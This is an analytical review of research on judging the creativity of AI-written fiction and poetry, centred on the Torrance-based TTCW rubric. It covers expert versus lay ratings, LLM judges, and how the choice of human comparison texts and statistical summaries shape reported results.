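In 1966, Ellis Paul Torrance published a set of tests for divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many varied and new answers to an open question. Some tasks are verbal, such as imagining the consequences of an improbable event, and others involve finishing an incomplete drawing (*Beyond Divergent Creativity*, 2026). A typical question, which *CreativityPrism* gives to language models, is what might happen if humans suddenly lost the ability to sleep.

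Someone might be asked what would happen if people no longer needed sleep, and answer that mattress makers would go bankrupt, parents would never have an evening to themselves, and cities would have to light their streets all night. Her fluency score depends on how many meaningful ideas she has, in this case three. Flexibility depends on how many kinds of idea they represent (business, family life and public services), originality on how unusual they are, and elaboration on how much detail she adds. The scores describe how she thinks, and raters don't have to judge the literary quality of her answers.

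Chakrabarty and colleagues wanted to judge finished stories rather than the process of writing them. Nobody can watch an author write a story that came out years ago, and people can't observe a language model's process in a form they can easily interpret. The researchers kept Torrance's four dimensions and, following the Consensual Assessment Technique, asked experts what each one should mean in short fiction.

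The new test uses Torrance's four terms but changes their meaning. Fluency originally meant the number of ideas, but now covers pacing, coherence and the ending. Flexibility meant variety across a person's answers, and now means variety within a single story. Research on the original test is therefore weak evidence that the new one works. The set of dimensions isn't fixed either, since *CreativityPrism* reports that the current version of Torrance's verbal test no longer scores elaboration.

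### From 126 suggestions to fourteen questions

Eight experts helped design the TTCW: three university teachers of creative writing, three MFA students, a writer of young adult fiction and a screenwriter. They had 20 minutes to write down up to five measures for each dimension, without looking at any fiction. They then read a very short story from *The New Yorker* and refined their lists, which came to 126 measures in all.

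Many of these measures overlapped. For instance, one expert wanted "3D characters", and another asked whether the piece made a flat character complex. Three of the researchers independently sorted the measures into groups, then resolved their differences with advice from a novelist and a professor of creative writing. They chose the best-worded measure from each of the fourteen resulting groups and used GPT-4 to rephrase it as a question if it wasn't one already. The questions are paraphrased below.

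| Dimension | Test | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Pacing | Does the story speed up and slow down at the right moments? |
| Fluency | Scene and summary | Does it balance dramatised scenes with summary and background? |
| Fluency | Language | Does it use idiom, metaphor or allusion with skill? |
| Fluency | Ending | Does the story earn its ending? |
| Fluency | Coherence | Do the parts make a unified, engaging and satisfying whole? |
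| Flexibility | Perspective | Does it present different points of view convincingly, even unlikeable ones? |
| Flexibility | Emotion | Does it balance characters' inner lives with outward action? |
| Flexibility | Structure | Does it take turns that are both surprising and fitting? |
| Originality | Theme | Would an average reader take a new idea away from it? |
| Originality | Thought | Is it free of clichés? |
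| Originality | Form | Does it have an original form? |
| Elaboration | Setting | Can the reader see, hear and feel its world? |
| Elaboration | Character | Is every character as complex as the story needs? |
| Elaboration | Subtext | Does it have meaning beneath the surface? |

Some tests had broad support. Six of the eight experts, for example, proposed something about character. But one lecturer in creative writing contributed to ten of the fourteen groups and was the only source for two of them, the ending and the balance of inner and outer life. With a different lecturer, the set of tests might have been noticeably different.

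The researchers chose yes-or-no answers because an older study of rating scales found that adding points to a scale made it neither more reliable nor more valid. A story's score is the number of tests it passes. Failing one test isn't meant to show that a story lacks creativity, because a good writer may have no use for, say, an unusual form.

### Four versions of each plot

The human stories were twelve pieces of 1,000 to 2,400 words that *The New Yorker* published between August 2020 and May 2023, including work by Haruki Murakami and the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux. GPT-4 reduced each story to a one-sentence plot, which people checked. GPT-3.5 (the model behind ChatGPT at the time), GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 then each wrote a "New Yorker-style" story from each plot. The shared plots were meant to separate the quality of the writing from the quality of the premise, since earlier research had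 found models weak at inventing plots.

The models tended to write stories 20% to 50% shorter than requested. Because raters in other research had favoured longer texts, the researchers asked the model to lengthen any story that was too short, and repeated the request until the story was within 200 words of the human version. This took up to 20 rounds.

Ten experts who had not helped design the tests rated the stories: four university teachers of creative writing, two literary agents and four writers with MFAs. Each received a set of four anonymous stories in random order. They answered all fourteen questions about each story, with a written reason for each answer, before reading the next. They also received a longer explanation of every question, which GPT-4 had drafted and experts had corrected. At the end, they ranked the four stories by preference and guessed whether each was by an experienced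 writer, an amateur or an AI.

Experts took 2 to 2.5 hours to judge a set of four stories and earned $80 per set, or $20 per story. This was about a hundred times what Karpinska and colleagues had paid crowdworkers per text, though those texts were much shorter. Three experts judged each set, for a total of 36 assessments and 2,016 answers.

### Pass rates

Each percentage below comes from 36 answers, three for each of the twelve stories. The last row converts the averages into the number of tests a typical story passed.

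| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 | *New Yorker* | Expert agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | 8.3% | 52.8% | 61.1% | 94.4% | 0.39 |
| Coherence | 22.2% | 33.3% | 55.6% | 91.7% | 0.27 |
| Ending | 8.3% | 19.4% | 33.3% | 91.7% | 0.48 |
| Thought (no clichés) | 2.8% | 44.4% | 19.4% | 91.7% | 0.40 |
| Form | 2.8% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 63.9% | 0.41 |
| Setting | 16.7% | 41.7% | 58.3% | 94.4% | 0.33 |
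| Character | 8.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 61.1% | 0.31 |
| Subtext | 2.8% | 11.1% | 5.6% | 88.9% | 0.66 |
| Average of all fourteen | 8.7% | 27.9% | 30.0% | 84.7% | 0.41 |
| Tests passed out of 14 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 11.9 | |

The *New Yorker* stories had the highest pass rate on all fourteen tests, but their lead over the best model varied widely. It was 33 percentage points on pacing and 78 on subtext. Claude's stories passed more than half the time on pacing, coherence, setting, and the balance of scene and summary. An expert would often have found them competently told but with little subtext.

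GPT-4 did better than Claude on originality, mostly because its stories passed the cliché test more than twice as often. In almost four out of ten answers, the experts found that even a *New Yorker* story by a famous author had at least one character who was too thin or was there only to serve the plot.

### One test in detail: subtext

Subtext is what a reader can infer from what characters do and leave unsaid. Chakrabarty and colleagues give the example of Ernest Hemingway's "Hills Like White Elephants", in which a couple discuss an abortion without naming it. To explain subtext to the experts, they described a polite conversation whose circumstances suggest hostility.

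One of the *New Yorker* stories, "Certain European Movies", follows a man and a woman on their last trip to the beach before they leave the residency where they met. He asks whether she saw him jump off a rock, and she didn't. She has been in the water too, and he hasn't noticed that her hair is dripping. A lecturer in creative writing passed the story, praising its "iceberg of subtext". The lecturer thought these small failures of attention showed a profound disconnect between the two, and he wondered why she put up with the man. A professor on the panel also passed it, pointing out that the woman seems carefree while she wishes for a beer and imagines that they would come to hate each other.

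The same lecturer picked out dialogue from a machine-written story in which Sarah tells Max that they have been avoiding the inevitable, have grown closer, and can't pretend nothing happened. Max replies, "How do we navigate this complexity without unraveling everything we've built?" The lecturer called this "clumsy exposition directed at the reader" and said it made no sense as speech between two people.

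Both passages show a couple about to part. In the first, the reader has to work out how far apart they are, while in the second, the characters explain their situation in full. No question on the test gives credit for clarity, though some readers might find the second passage clearer.

The experts agreed most closely about subtext and theme, with a kappa of 0.66 for each. They agreed least about coherence and the balance of scene and summary, with a kappa of 0.27 for each. The wording may be partly responsible, since the coherence question asks whether a story is unified, engaging and satisfying all at once. Two experts who both find a story unified but dull could easily give opposite answers.

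### Agreement on totals, rankings and guesses

Experts agreed more on how many tests a story passed than on whether it passed each one. The correlation between their totals was 0.69, where 1 would mean that they always rose and fell together. Chakrabarty and colleagues therefore recommend that a single expert administer all fourteen tests to a story.

A correlation of that size doesn't require much agreement about individual stories, because the four sources' average scores were so far apart. If the experts agreed only on the average for each source (11.9 tests for *The New Yorker*, 4.2 for Claude and so on), and their totals otherwise varied at random with a standard deviation of 2.7 tests, the correlation would still be about 0.69. The result is good evidence that experts can use these questions to separate published literary fiction from the output of 2023 models, but much weaker evidence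 that they would agree on which of two *New Yorker* stories is better.

The experts ranked the human-written story first in 32 of 36 assessments (89%). Claude's story came first in three of the other four, and GPT-3.5's came last about two-thirds of the time. But the experts ranked the stories after two hours of answering questions about clichés, endings and subtext, which may have affected what they valued in a story. One literary agent said they were used to asking more subjective questions, such as whether a story connected with the reader.

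The experts mostly attributed the human stories to experienced writers, and they attributed more than 80% of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stories to an AI. They were more likely to attribute Claude's stories to an amateur than to an AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that this was because the experts had seen more text from OpenAI's models. None of the stories were written by amateurs, but the researchers included that option to give the experts a finer scale for their guesses and to make it harder to work out how the sets were put together.

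These guesses raise a doubt about how blind the evaluation was. Experts judged between three and four sets on average, and some noticed phrases recurring across stories, such as "inky" skies and darkness. An expert who concluded that a story was machine-written might have marked it down for that reason. But the University of Michigan researchers found that disclosing an AI author lowered ratings by only about 6%. Claude's stories passed about 65% fewer tests than the human ones, so suspicion would have to lower scores far more than disclosure did to explain much of the difference.

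### The same models as judges

Chakrabarty and colleagues also gave the 48 stories and fourteen questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude. For many of the tests, they asked the model to list relevant details, such as every passage that appeals to one of the five senses, before answering yes or no. They then compared the answers with the majority verdict of the three experts. The average kappa was 0.016 for GPT-3.5, 0.035 for GPT-4 and −0.006 for Claude, so agreement was close to chance for all three. GPT-4 did best on clichés (0.31) and perspective (0.26). Adding examples of expert answers to the prompt made no significant difference on the few tests where the researchers tried it.

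A model can give sensible explanations for its judgments and still have a kappa of zero. GPT-4's comments on "Certain European Movies" are longer than the experts' but point to similar things, including the emotional distance at the beach and a photograph the man will delete before he goes home. Suppose the experts pass 12 of the 48 stories on subtext and a model passes all 48, with a plausible explanation each time. The model and the experts would agree on 25% of the stories, but this is also the agreement expected by chance, so kappa would be 0. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both had a kappa of 0.0 for subtext. Other patterns of answers can produce the same figure, but indiscriminate approval is a likely explanation, since a model told to look for merits can nearly always find some.

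The three judges had written 36 of the 48 stories and may have favoured their own kind of prose. *Fabula* treats the finding as applying to models from late 2023.

### Alternative explanations for the gap

The average difference between Claude's stories and the human ones was almost eight tests out of fourteen, but several features of the study could have inflated it.

The most obvious limitation is the choice of magazine. Marco and colleagues note that the human texts were highly literary, with no casual or middling writing, so the study may overstate the difference between machines and people in general. Chakrabarty and colleagues considered adding stories by amateurs but decided against it because of the cost, the lack of a clear definition of "amateur", and the risk that crowdworkers hired to write stories might use a chatbot. Without such stories, it is unclear whether 4.2 tests is a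 poor score or a normal one for an unpublished writer.

The study also used *The New Yorker* in three ways: its stories were the human standard, the models were told to imitate its style, and the eight designers refined their measures while looking at a story from its website. If the designers had used a detective story instead, they might have asked whether the clues were fair. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that their experts came from "highbrow" literary fiction and that the tests may carry a Western bias. For example, the perspective test disadvantages stories with a single viewpoint, and the form test disadvantages writers who work inventively within a traditional form.

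Repeatedly expanding the machine stories may have damaged them. One expert complained that after the climax the action kept falling and then "just plateaus until the thing finally ends". Another described stories that got stuck and repeated themselves. A model could easily produce both faults when told repeatedly to lengthen a finished story. It might also fill the space by explaining what the characters feel, which would remove any subtext. But expansion should have hurt pacing as much as anything, and pacing was the test on which GPT-4 and Claude did best. The researchers could have checked this by having experts rate some of the first drafts as well.

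Adding up passes gives every test the same weight, so a story loses as much for a conventional form as for weak characters, though many readers would mind weak characters much more. The tests also overlap. A lecturer on the panel remarked that it is hard to discuss pacing without discussing scene and summary, and the pass rates for those two tests are nearly identical, so a badly paced story may lose two points for one fault.

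The *New Yorker* stories led on all fourteen tests, so they would rank first under any set of positive weights. But the order of the models depends on the weighting. Counting the three originality tests double would move GPT-4 ahead of Claude, with averages of 27.1% and 26.5%.

Missing questions are harder to correct for than badly weighted ones. Two of the ten experts wanted a test of voice, the quality that makes a writer's prose recognisable, and one of them called voice a crucial aspect of good writing. A professor said that some stories "were excellent" despite failing particular tests, especially those on multiple viewpoints and innovative form. The only reference to the reader's enjoyment is the word "engaging" in the coherence test.

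The study also had no lay raters, and Chakrabarty and colleagues left it to future work to find out whether non-experts would give similar answers. The published results establish a gap between the two sets of texts only for experts applying this rubric. Lay readers might have agreed with the experts, passing the *New Yorker* stories on twelve tests and Claude's on four, or they might have passed both on nine, which would be a very large difference between the two groups of raters.

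### Later uses of the test

Researchers have since used the TTCW mainly to build automatic judges. *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) compares models by how many of the tests their stories pass, using an automated method based on reference texts. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) describes small language models trained to write reviews organised around the fourteen tests. It reports agreement as a weighted kappa, which penalises a near miss less than a large error. One model, Qwen3-8B, reached 0.71 for the ending and 0.54 for coherence, but only 0.36 for pacing and 0.29 for the balance of scene and summary. When its training included step-by-step reasoning traces, agreement fell to 0.25 on pacing but rose to 0.35 on scene and summary. These figures are not comparable with the near-zero ones from 2023, because the models had special training and the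 statistic is more forgiving.

The automated version of the test can also measure something different from the original. *CreativityPrism* uses only questions on which experts agreed at least moderately (a kappa of 0.4 or more). In the 2023 results, six tests reach that level: ending, perspective, subtext and the three for originality. Claude's stories passed more than half the time on only four tests, and none of those four is among the six. When only the six are counted, Claude's average falls from 30% to about 15% and GPT-4's from 28% to about 20%, while the human stories still pass about 81%. Selecting questions for reliability therefore lowers the machines' scores on the same stories and puts GPT-4 ahead of Claude.

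*NarrativeLoom* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used human experts, but to rate stories that people had written with an AI. The system offers suggestions from ten AI personas, which the writer selects and edits. In a study with 50 participants, experts rated these stories significantly higher on all four dimensions than stories that people had written with an ordinary chatbot. The *NarrativeLoom* stories were also significantly longer, and length alone can raise a rating. Chakrabarty and colleagues had worked hard to remove length differences from their own comparison for this reason.

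*CLIN* (2026) adapts the approach to short literary texts in Persian and gives people and language models the same questionnaire. Its rubric covers fluency, originality and elaboration but not flexibility, whereas the current verbal Torrance test omits elaboration. Rubrics described as Torrance-based can therefore measure different things.

None of these studies had a panel of experts apply all fourteen tests to stories written solely by a 2025 or 2026 model. The 30% pass rate is for Claude 1.3, and the later work gives no equivalent figure for its successors.

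A broader criticism concerns using human creativity tests on machines at all. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* covers word-association tests that psychologists developed for people, though not the TTCW. In one of them, the Divergent Association Task, the subject names ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible. Across dozens of models, scores on this task correlated with three rankings of creative writing at 0.49 to 0.76. Those rankings came from users' votes and model judges, so the correlations don't show that the task predicts experts' judgments.

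No test in that study significantly predicted how much a model's answers would vary when it gets the same open-ended prompt repeatedly. GPT-5.4 scored highest at naming unrelated words, yet 39 of its 40 lists included "quasar". The researchers also compared five models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. The average score rose from 77.4 to 81.4, while the number of different words a model used across 40 lists fell from 296 to 97.

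The TTCW also doesn't measure repetition across stories, because experts answer every question about one story at a time. A person who kept giving the same kind of answer would have scored lower on Torrance's flexibility measure, but a model could write nearly the same surprising story for every user and pass the TTCW's flexibility tests each time. The experts in 2023 noticed repetition across stories, but the rubric had no question where they could record it.

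## The human writing that machine stories are compared with

Stories from *The New Yorker* were about the hardest comparison that researchers could have set for a language model in 2023, and other studies have used much easier ones. This helps explain why BART-large, a small model from 2019, did better against human writing than the far stronger GPT-4 did.

To interpret a claim that a machine beat human writers, readers need to know who the humans were. Marco, Rello and Gonzalo (2024), in *Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing*, compared BART-large's work with synopses of little-known films from Wikipedia and film databases. Marco, Gonzalo and colleagues (2024), in *Pron vs Prompt*, compared GPT-4's work with that of Patricio Pron, a prize-winning novelist.

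*The Reader is the Metric*, by Marco and colleagues, lists who wrote and who judged the texts in six studies. People did the rating in five of them. These include the two synopsis experiments, the *New Yorker* comparison, the contest between students and twelve models in Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams's *A Confederacy of Models* (2023), and the poetry experiments in Porter and Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024).

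| Study | Machine | Human writers | Raters | Rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marco, Rello and Gonzalo | BART-large | Average writers | Lay readers | Machine |
| Porter and Machery | ChatGPT-3.5 | Famous poets | Lay readers | Machine |
| Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams | Twelve models | Writing students | Writing students | About equal |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1.3 | Professional writers | Experts | Humans |
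| *Pron vs Prompt* | GPT-4 | A leading novelist | Experts | Human |

Both expert panels compared machine stories with the work of professional writers. One of the two lay groups and the Mechanical Turk workers who rated the HANNA stories compared them with the work of average writers. So when an expert study and a lay study disagree, they often differ in the human writing they used as well as in their raters.

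### GPT-4 against a novelist

Pron and GPT-4 each invented 30 titles for imaginary films, and both then wrote a synopsis of about 600 words for each of the 60. Marco and colleagues wanted both to have the same task, unlike in the *New Yorker* study, where the models had to follow the authors' plots. GPT-4 wrote every synopsis once in Spanish and once in English, so it produced 120 texts and Pron produced 60.

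Six experts, five of whom taught writing, literature or translation, scored the texts from 0 to 3 without knowing who had written them. Three read everything in Spanish, and the other three, who were bilingual, read Pron's texts in Spanish and GPT-4's in English. Pron averaged 1.94 for creativity, about twice GPT-4's average in either language. For originality of style he averaged 1.70, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4 in English and 0.36 in Spanish. Experts gave GPT-4 the top mark for creativity eleven times, but no two experts gave it to the same text.

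The bilingual experts could have identified GPT-4's texts by their language, since GPT-4 wrote all the English ones. However, they guessed the author no better on average than the other three experts, and they rated Pron and GPT-4 closer together than the others did. All the experts got better at recognising GPT-4 as they read more of it, so the evaluation was probably less blind towards the end.

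Pron and GPT-4 each supplied half the titles, so the researchers could also test whether a better title leads to a better synopsis. Pron's titles included "Mental illness three days a week" and "The Lego woman", and GPT-4's included "Echoes of a lost dream" and "Echoes of the future". When GPT-4 worked from Pron's titles rather than its own, its marks were 57% higher for originality of style, 45% higher for suitability for an anthology and 30% higher for having a recognisable voice. Its marks for overall creativity also rose, but not by enough to rule out chance (p = 0.15).

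These percentages start from a low base. If both languages count equally, GPT-4's average for originality of style rose from about 0.4 to about 0.6, still far below Pron's 1.70. The statistical evidence is also modest, because the smallest p-values among the six qualities tested were 0.01, and a strict correction for six tests would require a value below about 0.008.

Pron's synopses scored 9% higher for creativity when he used GPT-4's titles instead of his own. He told the researchers that he disliked GPT-4's titles and had tried to "take them in completely different directions". In his highest-rated synopsis, written for GPT-4's title "Fragments of an invisible yesterday", Walt Disney's descendants revive Disney to run the company. GPT-4's highest-rated synopsis in each language used one of Pron's titles.

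Marco and colleagues argue that even supplying a title should count as co-authorship. By the same reasoning, the models in the *New Yorker* study had some help from the human authors because they used those authors' plots. It is unclear whether a model gains more from borrowing a good plot than it loses by having to follow it.

### BART-large against synopses of little-known films

Marco, Rello and Gonzalo trained BART-large on 42,049 film synopses and had it write new ones from titles alone. They chose 60 titles and paired each human synopsis with a machine one of similar length, typically a short paragraph. Each reader saw one synopsis per title, 30 by people and 30 by the model, and scored each from 0 to 4. The readers were 68 management students split among three versions of the experiment, and only 21 of them took part in the main blind comparison.

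| Quality | BART-large | Human writers |
|---|---|---|
| Readability (correct grammar) | 3.04 | 2.49 |
| Understandability | 2.49 | 2.13 |
| Relevance to the title | 2.31 | 1.88 |
| Information about the film | 2.16 | 1.94 |
| Attractiveness | 1.44 | 1.22 |
| Creativity | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| Overall | 2.11 | 1.85 |

More than three-quarters of the model's lead came from the first three qualities. The human texts scored poorly on grammar, which an editor could have corrected. The task also favoured the model on relevance, because the model worked only from the title, while the human writers were describing existing films. The human writers scored slightly higher on creativity, but the difference was not statistically significant.

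The researchers chose only films with fewer than 1,000 votes on IMDb so that readers would be unlikely to recognise them. These films had an average rating of 5.7, compared with 6.2 for those in the training set. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may partly explain why the model outscored the kind of writing it had learned from. A good writer may struggle to make a weak film sound attractive, a problem the model avoids because it invents its films.

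A linguist who examined the model's synopses found that only 68% were internally consistent. In one, a character's father dies in a car accident and later gets married. Readers still rated the model's synopses as making more sense than the human ones, so either the human synopses were hard to follow or readers missed many of the contradictions.

The other two versions of the experiment tested the effect of labels. Among 20 students who knew who or what had written each synopsis, the model's overall lead shrank from 0.26 points to 0.11. Another 27 students, who believed that a machine had written everything, still rated the model's synopses higher, by 2.15 to 1.93. The lead therefore didn't depend on readers mistaking the machine's work for a person's.

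### Twelve models against writing students

Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams asked students and models for an epic account of a fight between a pterodactyl and Ignatius J. Reilly, the hero of John Kennedy Toole's comic novel *A Confederacy of Dunces*. They chose this subject because the models were unlikely to have seen anything like it in training. Five honours and postgraduate students of creative writing wrote one story each, and twelve models wrote five each. Ten students with similar training each rated 13 stories, one from every model and one by a person, scoring each story out of ten on ten criteria.

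GPT-4 averaged 80.2 points out of 100, Claude 1.2 averaged 74.4 and the students 70.1. The students outscored the other ten models and had the highest average for originality, 8.0 to GPT-4's 7.6. More than half of GPT-4's ten-point lead over the students came from two criteria, use of the epic genre (8.1 to 4.9) and the combat scene (8.5 to 6.3). Both measure how well a writer followed this particular request, so GPT-4's lead might have been smaller if writers had chosen their own subject.

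With only five human stories, one poor story could lower the students' average considerably. GPT-4's overall scores did not differ from the students' by a statistically significant amount. The difference became significant when the researchers counted each of the ten criteria as a separate score (p = 0.00031), but the ten scores that one rater gives to one story are not independent. In the acknowledgements, the researchers thank only ten volunteers for writing and grading, although the study had five writers and ten raters. Some people probably did both, and a rater who recognised her own story would not have been judging it blind.

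In the comparisons that Marco and colleagues derived from these ratings, readers preferred the machine's story only 22.95% of the time. This is compatible with GPT-4's high score because the figure covers all twelve models, including the weakest, Alpaca, which averaged 32.1 points. In the *New Yorker* data, the machine's story was preferred 2.16% of the time.

Both studies tested GPT-4, so the age of the models can't explain why it matched writing students in one and lost heavily to *New Yorker* authors in the other. Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams suggest this happened mainly because the *New Yorker* authors were highly successful and had written freely, while the models had to adapt to the authors' plots. They also list differences in length, rubric, number of prompts and possible overlap with the models' training data, but they don't mention that the raters were students in one study and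 professionals in the other. The choice of human texts could plausibly explain the different results, but these two studies can't separate its effect from that of the raters.

### ChatGPT against famous poets

Weak human writing can't explain every lay preference for machine writing. Porter and Machery compared ChatGPT-3.5 with ten poets, including Chaucer, Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson, T. S. Eliot and Sylvia Plath. They chose five fairly short, less familiar poems by each poet, then asked ChatGPT for short poems in that poet's style and used the first five results, whatever their quality. In one experiment, according to Nature Asia, 1,634 people tried to tell the real poems from the imitations, and 46.6% of their answers were correct. In the other, readers scored ten poems, half of them by ChatGPT, on fourteen qualities such as rhythm, beauty and originality, and tended to score ChatGPT's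 poems higher.

Porter and Machery think readers preferred ChatGPT's poems partly because they were easier to understand. In the recognition experiment, participants wrote "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems than about ChatGPT's. Most participants had little experience of poetry, and 90.4% read it no more than a few times a year. When such readers are judging, a difficult poem by Eliot may be weak competition, even though a critic would consider it very strong.

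In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, the computer scientist Davis (2024) accepts this explanation and says that preferring a cheerful, shallow poem may be perfectly reasonable. But he thinks the choice of poets put the human poems at a disadvantage. Most of the poets were not writing for a mass audience, and readers might have liked poems by Longfellow, Kipling or Robert Frost better. Four of the five Chaucer poems were in the original Middle English, which few people can read comfortably.

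Davis also objects to calling the two kinds of poem indistinguishable. Nearly all of ChatGPT's poems used regular metre and simple rhymes, mostly in four-line stanzas. He found that a short rule based on stanza and rhyme correctly classified about 88% of the poems in the experiment. The participants could have learned to tell the two kinds apart from a few examples, so their failure reflects their expectations more than ChatGPT's skill at imitation.

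Some of the machine-generated poems copied the poets they were meant to imitate. One Chaucer imitation just quoted the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*, and a Dickinson imitation began with an entire stanza of hers. These cases are too few to explain the overall result, but they show that researchers need to check for copying when a model imitates a famous writer.

Lit Hub's *On the Report of Poetry's Death* argues that rhyme may have helped ChatGPT because it was the only specific, easily recognised formal feature among the qualities readers rated. Davis's list of the fourteen qualities includes rhythm and sound but not rhyme, though regular rhymes could still have raised those two scores.

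The lay readers in Sears and Weisberg's experiment also rated ChatGPT's fiction higher than stories from literary journals, though there were only three journal stories. Readers may enjoy a trite poem for its sound, but short stories rarely rhyme and have to hold a reader's attention for several pages, so rhyme would not explain this result.

### The same texts and task for both groups

None of the five studies in the table had experts compare a machine with ordinary writers, so experts' low ratings for machines could partly reflect the comparison with professionals. A better experiment would have experts and lay readers all rate the same stories by amateurs, professionals and a model, using the same questions. If the choice of human text explained the conflict between expert and lay ratings, both groups would rank the model in roughly the same place, perhaps above the amateurs and below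 the professionals. They would rank the stories differently if the conflict came from taste.

The writers would also need the same prompt as the model and similar length limits. Selection affects the comparison too, since editors choose which stories a magazine publishes, while Porter and Machery used ChatGPT's first attempts. A researcher could collect new work from the writers and the model and either use all of it or have an editor choose the best from each.

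In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024), two trained judges and 96 lay readers from Prolific rated the same 431 stories by amateurs and language models. The collection included no stories by professional writers. The judges were psychology graduate students with creative writing experience, so they were less specialised than the panels of novelists, agents and writing teachers in other studies. The researchers averaged the two judges' scores but took the median of five lay ratings for each story, to limit the influence of extreme marks. This difference can create a small gap between the groups' scores even when their opinions are similar, so summarising both sets of ratings in the same way would be safer.

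## The same passages judged by both groups

In the 2025 experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated lay readers judged the same pairs of passages and answered the same questions. The researchers wanted evidence for a legal dispute about whether companies may train models on copyrighted books. Part of that dispute is whether machine-written imitations could take sales from the authors they imitate, so every passage imitated a known author.

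### The writing and judging tasks

Five PhD students in English literature helped the researchers choose 50 authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie, Margaret Atwood and Ernest Hemingway. For each author, they prepared a prompt with 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style, and a detailed summary of one published passage. In the summary of a passage by Ottessa Moshfegh, for example, the narrator buys a television and video recorder on 11 September 2001. She then keeps rewatching footage of a woman who leaps from the North Tower and looks like her missing friend Reva.

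Three writers retold each author's passage in that author's style, producing 150 human passages of up to 450 words. The writers chose whom to imitate, had no deadline and earned $75 per passage. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote one passage per author from the same prompts. The researchers used in-context prompting, which gives a model instructions and samples without changing its weights. They then paired each human passage with a machine passage for the same author.

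To judge quality, readers chose the better-written of the two passages after being told to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness. To judge style, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the imitation closer to it. They were not told who or what had written the imitations. Three experts and 19 lay readers judged each pair on each question, and every reader explained each choice in two or three sentences. The experts were the 28 people who had written the human passages, but none judged their own work.

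The researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write their explanations. Thirty seconds isn't long enough to read two 450-word passages, so the cutoff could catch only the most careless readers. Having to write an explanation probably discouraged some of the others from rushing.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* covers the same experiment with an earlier group of 131 lay judges and counts majority verdicts instead of individual ones. The two papers therefore give different percentages for largely the same evidence.

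### What the odds ratios mean

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their main results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a passage that readers choose 75% of the time has odds of 3. The odds ratio in this experiment is:

OR = odds that readers choose the machine's passage / odds that they choose the human passage

If readers choose the machine's passage with probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p), and the odds for the human passage are (1 − p) / p. Dividing one by the other gives (p / (1 − p))². Solving for p then gives:

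p = √OR / (1 + √OR)

For example, one of the experts' odds ratios is 8.16. Its square root is about 2.86, and 2.86 / 3.86 is 0.74, so the experts chose the machine's passage 74% of the time. That is nearly three times as often as the human passage, not eight times. The paper describes the experts' opposite verdict on the prompted models as "six- to eight-fold preferences for human excerpts", but this also refers to odds. The experts chose the human passage about two and a half times as often as the machine's there.

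The percentages below come from the paper's supplement. The formula reproduces all four figures for the fine-tuned model. For the prompted models it is off by up to about one percentage point, because the odds ratio averages the results for three models.

| Passages and question | Experts' odds ratio | Experts choosing the machine | Lay readers' odds ratio | Lay readers choosing the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
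| Prompted models, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o, quality | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Prompted models, style | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o, style | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |

When the models worked only from prompts, experts judged the human passages better in quality, while lay readers favored the machine-generated ones. The experts' preference was much stronger, since lay readers still chose the human passage more than four times in ten. Lay readers were evenly divided on which imitation was closer in style to the original passage, even though they could see the original.

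The average for the three prompted models hides large differences between them. On quality, experts chose Claude's passage 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 33% to 54%), so they may have had no real preference between Claude and the human writers. They chose GPT-4o's and Gemini's passages only 19% of the time. Lay readers chose GPT-4o's passage 62% of the time, Claude's 60% and Gemini's 50%. The gap between the groups was 43 percentage points for GPT-4o but only 16 for Claude, so a study with only one of these models could have found a much larger or smaller conflict.

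### Why majority voting gives 82.7%

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* reports that experts preferred the human writing in 82.7% of the prompted pairs. The supplement to the larger study implies that experts chose the human writing in 327 of their 450 individual judgements, or 72.7%. Both papers describe 28 experts, 150 pairs and three experts per pair, and report the same level of agreement, so they almost certainly summarise the same votes.

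The difference arises because a 2–1 vote gives the same majority verdict as a 3–0 vote. The papers don't publish a breakdown of the votes, but the breakdown below reproduces both percentages and the reported agreement.

| Votes for human and machine | Pairs | Votes for human | Votes for machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 75 | 225 | 0 |
| 2–1 | 49 | 98 | 49 |
| 1–2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 0–3 | 22 | 0 | 66 |
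| Total | 150 | 327 | 123 |

By majority vote among three experts, the human passage won 124 of the 150 pairs (82.7%), 75 of them unanimously and 49 by two votes to one. A typical expert preferred the human passage in about 73% of pairs. The panel's figure is higher because majority voting discards 49 votes for the machine and only four for the human writers.

Majority voting doesn't always have such a large effect. On style, experts chose the human passage in 71% of individual judgements and 72% of majority verdicts. The two figures are probably close because the 2–1 votes split more evenly between human and machine.

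The 44.0% for lay judges also counts majority verdicts, with five votes per pair. With 150 pairs, a result between 42% and 58% would be likely even if lay judges had no preference, so 44.0% is weak evidence that they prefer machine writing. The earlier paper's abstract nevertheless states that lay judges "consistently preferred AI writing", while its results section describes no clear preference. The later sample of 516 people is much better evidence. Its odds ratio of 1.82 has a 95% confidence interval from 1.53 to 2.15, which corresponds to lay readers choosing the machine's passage between 55% and 59% of the time.

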